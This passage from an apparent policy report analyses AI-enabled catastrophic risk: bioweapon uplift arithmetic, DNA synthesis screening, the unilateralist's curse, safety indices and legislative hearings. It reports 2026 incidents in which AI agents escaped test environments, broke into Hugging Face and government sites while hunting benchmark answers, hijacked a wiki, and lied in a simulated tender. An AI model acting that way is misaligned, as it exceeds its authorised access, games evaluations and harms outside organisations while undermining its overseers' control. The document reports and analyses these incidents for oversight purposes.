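| $10,000 | 217 | 20% | 89% |
| $100,000 | 2,173 | 89% | Nearly 100% |

A tester who makes ten attempts at a task with a 1 percent success rate has about a 90 percent chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the model can't do it. A gang with $10,000 to spend on repeated attempts would probably succeed. Evaluators therefore need to ask what a model can do with each kind of attacker's budget. Criminals who use stolen access keys, as in the case Anthropic described, may not pay for the computing at all.

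The table overstates the effect in one way, since real attempts are not independent. A model may fail at the same step every time, and hundreds of noisy attempts on one network would alert a competent defender. But an attacker can spread the attempts across hundreds of networks. An attacker cannot do the same in a biology laboratory, where each attempt takes weeks of work and more materials.

### How a small uplift can matter

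Even a weak effect like the one Hong and colleagues estimated could be important for biological weapons, because a successful attack might kill so many people. The earlier formula for risk can show this, with willing groups and their attempts as the threat:

Expected deaths a year = willing groups × attempts per group a year × chance of success × deaths per success

All the numbers in this table are invented, apart from the uplift of about 1.4.

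| Case | Willing groups | Attempts per group a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Middle, with 1.4× uplift | 5 | 0.2 | 0.14% | 1 million | 1,400 |
| Middle, with uplift and twice as many groups | 10 | 0.2 | 0.14% | 1 million | 2,800 |
| High | 20 | 0.5 | 1% | 10 million | 1 million |

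In the middle case, the uplift raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from one in 1,000 to about one in 700. Hardly anyone would notice, since most decades would pass without an attack either way, but it adds 400 expected deaths a year. If the same uplift applied to 100 ordinary bomb plots a year, with a 30 percent success rate and five deaths per success, the expected toll would rise by 60, from 150 to 210.

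The low and high cases differ by a factor of a million, and neither is absurd. The uncertainty about uplift looks small by comparison. Replacing 1.4 with the ends of the trial's interval gives a middle case of 740 or 2,620 deaths. Laboratory trials can narrow that range, but they can't show how many groups want such a weapon or whether AI would lead more of them to try, and those unknowns could matter more.

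The total risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to novices' success, because novices are just one possible cause of an outbreak, alongside states, experts and laboratory accidents. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. When the forecasters imagined a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose only to 0.7 percent.

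Most of those forecasters had expected AI to help the novices more than it did. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. They expected that if the trial were repeated, 7 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

Other experts are much more pessimistic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts. On average, they saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would lead to catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions, or about 2 percent a year or more. The two surveys asked about different things, since Saeri's included attacks by governments and counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. But the estimates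 differ so much that no single figure deserves much trust.

### Checks on DNA orders

A safeguard outside the AI model can work whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. The most developed example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Before making the DNA a laboratory has ordered, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This gives defenders a chance to stop someone who has learned a great deal from AI but still needs the material.

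The United States has tightened its rules but does not yet require every supplier to screen. A 2024 framework directed researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, according to the US health department page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by ASPR. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The new policy takes effect in stages and will apply fully from October 2027.

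The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

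The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that receive no federal money. A supplier may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Terrorists are unlikely to receive federal research grants, so the policy protects against them mainly if suppliers screen all their customers. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, and two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could become such a law. NTI, which campaigns for one, hopes Congress will pass it early in 2027.

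王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticism from a *Science* article. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks people could evade the 50-unit threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, so the many already in use could still be misused. She also notes that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to carry out its role.

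AI can also weaken the screening. According to Hindustan Times, researchers showed in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned sequences could get past suppliers' screening software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. This suggests that screening can keep up, provided someone pays for constant updates.

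AI companies have an interest in screening because it lets them rely less on their own filters. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

American rules don't bind suppliers abroad, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. It also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law. Until such laws cover most suppliers, a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't screen orders.

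## How dangerous is a careless developer with no hostile intent?

A developer with no hostile intent can still cause harm by mistake, as leading American companies did several times in 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face in July without being told to. The damage reported so far looks limited, but the danger grows with the number of developers and the abilities of their models. The threat of punishment is also less effective at preventing mistakes than deliberate attacks.

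### Why deterrence works differently on mistakes

A careless developer may test a model too little to learn what it can do, or release it before fixing a known problem. The developer may also fail at containment, the practice of keeping a model away from outside systems during testing.

A careless developer usually expects nothing to go wrong, so it gives little weight to the penalty for an accident, whereas a government planning an attack knows what it is about to do and can weigh the gains against the likely retaliation. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $1 billion in fines and damages, and its true chance is 5 percent. The expected loss is $50 million, so a $10 million test that would catch the fault is well worth the price. But if the developer believes the chance is 0.1 percent, it expects to lose only $1 million and skips the test. Even a penalty ten times as large would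 raise the loss it expects only to $10 million, the price of the test.

A rule requiring the test before release avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Warnings and technical advice can also help, since a developer with no hostile aim generally wants to know about a fault. Heavy penalties, however, give developers a reason to hide accidents that others could learn from.

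### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer is fairly careful, the chance that somebody makes a bad release rises with the number of developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, even if the others disagree. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

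If each of n developers independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous release safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it follows the same formula as repeated hacking attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Developers | Chance of a release if p is 1% | Chance if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 23% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |

The probability p depends on how harmful the release would be and how well developers can judge it. Bostrom and colleagues treat each estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the release has a true value of −1, meaning it does more harm than good. Each developer then has a 16 percent chance of thinking it worthwhile, and with five developers the chance of a release is 58 percent. For a much worse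 release, with a value of −2, the figures are 2.3 and 11 percent. The curse is therefore strongest for somewhat harmful releases, because most people can recognise a disastrous one. But if poor testing doubles the size of the errors, the chance of the disastrous release also rises to 58 percent.

Every developer in this model wants what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Punishing bad motives therefore wouldn't remove the curse, although commercial pressure can make it worse by raising p for every developer.

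The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that unilateral action is a problem, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether history supports more conformity. Many advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg probably wouldn't have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The essay's objection has some force for AI, since withholding a useful model also does harm. It is weaker for open weights, because nobody can take them back if the optimists are wrong.

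### Shared errors, shared information and restraint

The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but many of them use the same tests, tools and contractors. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of error, and half of that chance comes from a flaw they all share. The chance of at least one bad release is then 25 percent, compared with 40 percent if their errors were independent. However, the chance that all ten make the error rises from practically zero to 2.5 percent. In that case, no developer has a correct result that might alert the others.

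Sharing information can reduce the risk much more. If the five developers averaged their estimates of the release with a value of −1 and acted on the result, the chance of a release would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. Averaging only cancels errors that differ between developers, so it wouldn't help with a flaw in a test they all used. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep results secret, and some details of a dangerous capability are unsafe to share. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

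Developers can reduce the risk of a bad release even when they disagree about which models are safe. Suppose the ten developers with a 5 percent error rate each promise not to release a model unless at least one other developer also judges it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance of a bad release drops from 40 to 8.6 percent. If one of the ten refuses to join, the chance is about 12 percent, assuming that developer is as careful as the rest. That assumption is optimistic, because the developer most confident in its own judgement has the least reason to join. The rule would also block some good releases.

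A developer can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Before acting, it can ask why all the others have held back, and what it should conclude if its own estimate of the action's value is the highest. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but each of four should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* mainly argues that the curse affects people less if they take their own fallibility into account, because they act more cautiously. A careless developer remains exposed to the curse because it does not make this allowance.

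### The agents that got out

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later. If the target had been a defence ministry, its staff might have spent those five days suspecting a foreign government.

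Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were trying to pass a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Delangue, the company's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part either.

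According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI concluded that alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

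In an earlier case, between May and June, OpenAI agents reportedly took over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages there, including answers to test tasks and advice on getting around restrictions. This account comes from *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a warning from China's Ministry of State Security. The ministry has an obvious interest in publicising an American company's failures, though OpenAI's own report also dates the behaviour to May.

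Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the missed warnings came earlier, and the public has to rely on OpenAI for information about them.

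Other American developers had similar accidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all traced escapes to an error by the same evaluation partner, Irregular. That error can't explain everything that went wrong at OpenAI, which missed warnings, but it shows that one contractor's mistake can affect three competitors with separate safety teams.

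METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. The risk of an escape grows with the number of tests as well as the number of companies. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping in each test run, a developer that does 1,000 independent runs has a 63 percent chance of at least one escape.

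### Similar behaviour in Chinese models

Chinese models have shown much of the same behaviour in experiments, but the public record contains no break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one study, agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender. Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded a shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Researchers designed many of the experiments to provoke failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

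Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for tests. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the American company Frontier Security ran the test with free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and that Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites. The model exploited a configuration error without needing a new software flaw. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reports that Frontier blamed the model's lack of guardrails but warned that other capable models could probably escape the same way. Kimi K3 was well below the leading American models at hacking in government tests that NIST published, which limits what it could have done outside the sandbox.

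Inc. Russia (2026) describes a less clear case from that autumn, reported by an international group of researchers. Between 28 September and 8 October, more than a dozen agents in the cloud service of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, made about 2,800 attempts to get into Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. The agents looked for ways around Amap's defences when these blocked them, but most attempts didn't get far, and the researchers saw no sign that the agents reached closed systems. The researchers presume that the agents used Chinese models but do not know which, or what the agents were ultimately trying to do. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba commented.

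China's shorter record of incidents could reflect better containment, weaker models or less disclosure. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, told Reuters that Chinese incidents might not become public. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that American companies now discuss. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke expects worse incidents eventually because Chinese developers are only months behind and are investing heavily in agents. She also cites a paper co-written by DeepSeek's chief executive that calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". Her forecast seems reasonable, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether Chinese developers are more or less careful with their agents than American ones.

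### Comparing developers' safety practice

The broadest comparison across countries is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded nine developers. The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The December 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

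| Developer | Home country | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, owned by a US company | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.AI | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
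| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

The five American-owned developers score better on average than the three Chinese ones, at 1.78 against 0.74. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the two averages. Small changes since December mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a new expert joined the panel.

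No company, including the leaders, scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold, some of them citing competitors. The experts called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

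The index partly measures how willing a company is to explain itself. The four developers that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another is endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which a careful company might reasonably decline to do. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Because Mistral publishes open models, this objection is reasonable for measures that depend on watching users, but not for testing before release, which matters more when nobody can recall the model.

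The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to take official reports as truthful and can't always tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights, and it may undervalue safety culture. The index can therefore miss a lot, as it did with OpenAI. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company had published a broad set of evaluations and worked with many outside testers. But when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI's agents were already showing the behaviour that led to the July break-in.

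Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. Testing the models directly lets outsiders rely less on what companies publish. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. However, such tests can't show how well a developer contains its unreleased models.

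External auditors with access to a company's records and staff could see more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. Their usefulness will depend heavily on who decides what they may examine, as the one-week limit on the Hugging Face review showed.

### Where the careless developer is

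A developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether it is careless. The three failing grades went to an American company, a Chinese company and a company from France, an American ally. The July break-in was largely a domestic matter for the United States, since Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. To the Germans whose wiki the agents took over, OpenAI was a careless developer in an allied country, while to China's security ministry it was one in a rival country.

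Sometimes someone other than the developer is careless. In the Kimi K3 case, American testers ran a Chinese model in a British sandbox with a configuration error. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes responsible for containing it, so one developer's release can create thousands of places where containment might fail.

A country's own rules help most when they cover the least careful developer. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and a tenth has a 50 percent chance. The chance of at least one bad release is 54 percent. Halving the error rate of the nine careful developers lowers it only to 52 percent, while halving that of the tenth lowers it to 31 percent. A domestic rule therefore achieves little if the tenth developer is abroad. Bostrom and colleagues warn that relying on national laws recreates the unilateralist's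 curse between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it.

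## What can a legislative hearing do about actors outside its reach?

Legislators can't make a terrorist, a foreign ministry or a developer abroad attend a hearing, and a hearing doesn't bind anyone's later conduct. But they can question the companies whose models and chips such actors want, and the officials who decide what may leave the country. Under such questioning in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive publicly admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China, which he had long denied.

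### Invitations, subpoenas and laws

At a hearing, legislators question witnesses, usually in public and often under oath. Many witnesses are invited and can decline. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, invited Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, to testify about export controls and his company's business in China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Huang declined and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*.

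A subpoena is harder to refuse. It orders a person to testify or hand over documents, and the legislature can ask a court to enforce it. But it works only on people the court can reach, so a subpoena from Congress generally has no force over a foreigner who stays abroad. Even at home, the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, has usually declined to act against officials who refuse to testify because the president told them not to.

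A hearing leaves a record. Legislators can use it to learn what a new law needs to cover, and prosecutors can compare the sworn answers with documents. But changing what companies do requires other powers. A legislature can pass a statute that sets duties and penalties. A regulator applies the statute, for example by granting or refusing licences, and a court decides whether someone has broken it.

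The Nvidia affair involves all these powers. Congress passed the law on export controls, and the Commerce Department decides which foreign companies go on its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy. Federal prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia, and only a court could convict anyone of smuggling. According to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had wanted one suspected company on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Senators can ask why Commerce did not act, but they can't add a company to the list at a hearing.

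### Three hearings compared

| | New York City Council, 5 October | Australian parliamentary committee, 6 October | US Senate Banking Committee, 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom members wanted | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | OpenAI, preferably its chief executive, and other AI companies | Nvidia's chief executive |
| Who came | The first four; SpaceXAI by video on 16 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer; executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Nvidia's chief executive |
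| What members learned | How the companies describe their safety measures, and why some former employees doubt them | That the government might never have found OpenAI's breach by itself | That smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, and why Nvidia stopped supplying one customer |
| Action afterwards or already under way | Ten city bills under consideration | A government taskforce; mandatory incident reporting under consideration | A conditional subpoena for the Commerce Secretary; more hearings planned |

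New York's council had the narrowest powers of the three bodies. According to Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento*, four of the five companies agreed to attend after Julie Menin, the council's speaker, threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had not replied, so she subpoenaed it. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the company said it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. The council then said it would go to court. SpaceX gave in two days later, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*, and one of its executives testified by video on 16 October.

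The executive testified under subpoena, but Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that the witness avoided questions about the dismissal of Devin Kim, an early employee who had told the council that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Menin said she had found within seconds that the company's Grok model would make sexualised images with her face, and she called the testimony not credible. The hearing was a useful check on the company's claims, though it had little to do with foreign attackers.

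The main session on 5 October lasted nearly ten hours. The companies testified under oath, council members asked whether they could quantify the risk of catastrophe, and Google's representative supported a comprehensive federal framework. Menin pressed the companies to commit to withholding any model that failed its safety tests. Such a commitment would be on the public record, but unlike a statute, it would not impose a legal duty.

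The council's bills would go further, with outside checks on AI systems, a way for people to shut models down, and a right for New Yorkers to sue over harm from AI agents. Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) reports a proposed fine of $25,000 each time a company deploys a system without the required check. A single fine would be negligible for SpaceX, which is worth more than $2 trillion, so the penalty's effect would depend largely on what counts as a separate deployment.

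### A foreign company in Sydney

Of the three hearings, the Australian one comes closest to testing a legislature's power over actors outside its reach, because the company it examined was foreign. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The committee had no practical way to compel Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to leave the United States, and he declined to appear. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company instead sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who began with an apology.

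Much of the criticism was about delay. The agents got into the Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, in an email to a publicly listed address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might not have come to light without the email. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that this let the company alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

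OpenAI had reasons to cooperate that didn't depend on a subpoena. It wanted good relations with the Australian government and was setting up a local taskforce on AI risks. Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. A foreign developer with no customers or plans in Australia would have had much less reason to send anyone.

An earlier Australian inquiry suggests that a hearing can be slow to produce a law. In 2024, after eight months of work on AI, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* quotes the committee's complaint about the large technology companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions". Nearly two years later, the government was still considering whether the industry needed further regulation.

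### What Huang admitted

Huang had spoken to senators before, but not in public. In December 2025 he met privately with Republicans, and Fortune (2025) reports that Democrats were excluded. In 2026 he had a private dinner with Republican senators after declining Warren's invitation. Such meetings involve no oath and leave no public transcript, so a company can lobby without the scrutiny of a hearing.

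US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. This was his first public acknowledgement that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Nvidia staff who visited its data centres got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the machines (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

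The admission confirms that chips leaked but not how many, or who diverted them. Huang said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* notes that he also acknowledged the company might have been smuggling in 2025, which seems to contradict this. He repeatedly said he did not know or could not recall, including when senators asked whether he had discussed the sales ban with Alice Huang. Prosecutors can test such answers against messages and other records, which is one reason the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve them all.

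The next important witness may be Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, because his department can restrict foreign companies, while Nvidia can only refuse to sell to them. Critics accuse him of ignoring warnings about Megaspeed. He agreed to testify on 10 December, but Republican senators later said he had withdrawn. The committee then announced a closed interview on 17 December, but after members of both parties objected, Lutnick agreed to a public hearing that day, according to Mint's *‘I have nothing to hide’*. The committee voted to let Scott subpoena him if he stays away. Nvidia directors may also face subpoenas.

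### Which instruments reach which actors

The next table compares hearings with other policy tools. "Reach" means that a government can penalize an actor or cut off something it needs, though this may not be enough to stop it. The entries are judgements, and cases vary.

| Actor | Hearing | Domestic safety law | Criminal law | Export control | Sanctions | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic laboratories and chip makers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as sellers | Yes, through bans on dealing with targets | Through domestic law |
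| Foreign developers with customers in the country | Partly, if they value the market | Yes, for what they offer there | Partly | Yes, as buyers | Yes | If their government joins |
| Foreign developers that only publish weights | No | Barely | Rarely | Yes, as buyers | Partly | If their government joins |
| Rival governments | No | No | Hardly | Yes, as buyers | Yes | If they join |
| State-backed hackers | No | Only through services they use | Charges are possible, arrests rare | Partly | Partly | Through their sponsor |
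| Criminals | Rarely | Only through services they use | Yes, but abroad only with local help | Hardly | Partly, through their money | Through police cooperation |
| Terrorist groups | No | Only through services they use | Yes, if police find them | Hardly | Partly, through their money | Through police cooperation |
| Lone attackers | No | Only through services they use | Yes, but often too late | No | Hardly | Hardly |

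Domestic safety law reaches most attackers only if they use the services of a company that obeys it. A law can require an AI service to watch for misuse and close abusers' accounts, including those of foreign criminals. That requirement does not affect a criminal who runs a downloaded model on rented chips, unless the law also covers the company renting out the chips.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe could ignore a fine, and Europeans might still find copies of its model's weights online. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrain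 a rival army.

California requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Both deadlines are much shorter than the 12 weeks that passed before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, although the laws' definitions of a reportable incident might not cover a breach in which nobody was hurt. These state laws can make the leading laboratories more careful and give governments earlier warnings, but they are not designed to find a terrorist who has downloaded a model.

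The White House accord of September 2026 covers fewer companies and has less force. Trump signed it with the heads of six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. An Associated Press article published by WPXI describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord might reduce accidents in the United States, but it places no obligation on DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral.

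### Do hearings miss the threat?

Critics of hearings can fairly object that the most hostile actors never testify. No committee will question an extortion gang about which model it uses, and Moonshot and Z.AI do not have to tell the Senate why they publish their weights. Even in the Nvidia case, Huang blamed smuggling on companies "down the road from our customers' customers' customers". Witnesses from one end of a supply chain can tell a committee only what they know and are willing to admit.

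Legislators can still question the companies that supply much of what these actors want. Thieves want the weights of American models, distillers send requests to American services, and Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips. These companies also have information that nobody else can supply, such as which of RAND's security levels their laboratories have reached. A committee could take sworn testimony from each laboratory on its level and demand the results of outside tests, in a closed session if the answers would help thieves.

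Hearings can also prompt defences against actors who will never attend one. Kwon told the Australian committee that organisations should protect their websites better against AI agents. OpenAI's agents had got in by accident, he said, but other people might do the same on purpose. The Australian government is reviewing its computer systems, and foreign spies and criminals won't be able to use any flaw it fixes.

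In the earlier example of the electricity company, a domestic rule that stopped two of the eight attacks lowered the expected loss from $24 million to $18 million. Better defences that cut each attack's chance of success from 15 to 10 percent would lower it to $16 million, and nobody would have to identify the attackers. The legislature would still have to fund the repairs, and somebody would have to carry them out.

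The criticism also assumes that the main danger is foreign. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told New York's council that AI pursuing the wrong goals could eventually pose a greater threat than China's AI ambitions, according to RTTNews (2026). He thinks the United States could be racing to build its own adversary. If he is right, the people legislators most need to question work at American laboratories. His claim is a forecast, but the year's accidents at American companies show that some of the risk comes from them.

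The criticism is strongest for open-weight models from abroad. American legislators can question American companies that host these models or supply chips to their developers, but those companies may know little about the models' safety. As these models improve, domestic hearings will address a smaller share of the danger.

### Secrets, committees and delay

Much of the evidence about foreign spies is classified, so a public hearing can cover only part of it. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to attend a classified session on 9 December about intelligence agencies' dealings with the company and foreign espionage against it. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Summoned For December 9 US House Intelligence Hearing* reports that members also want to discuss how those agencies oversee transfers of advanced technology. Members can ask about sources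 and methods that can't be discussed in public, but voters will have to take much of the result on trust.

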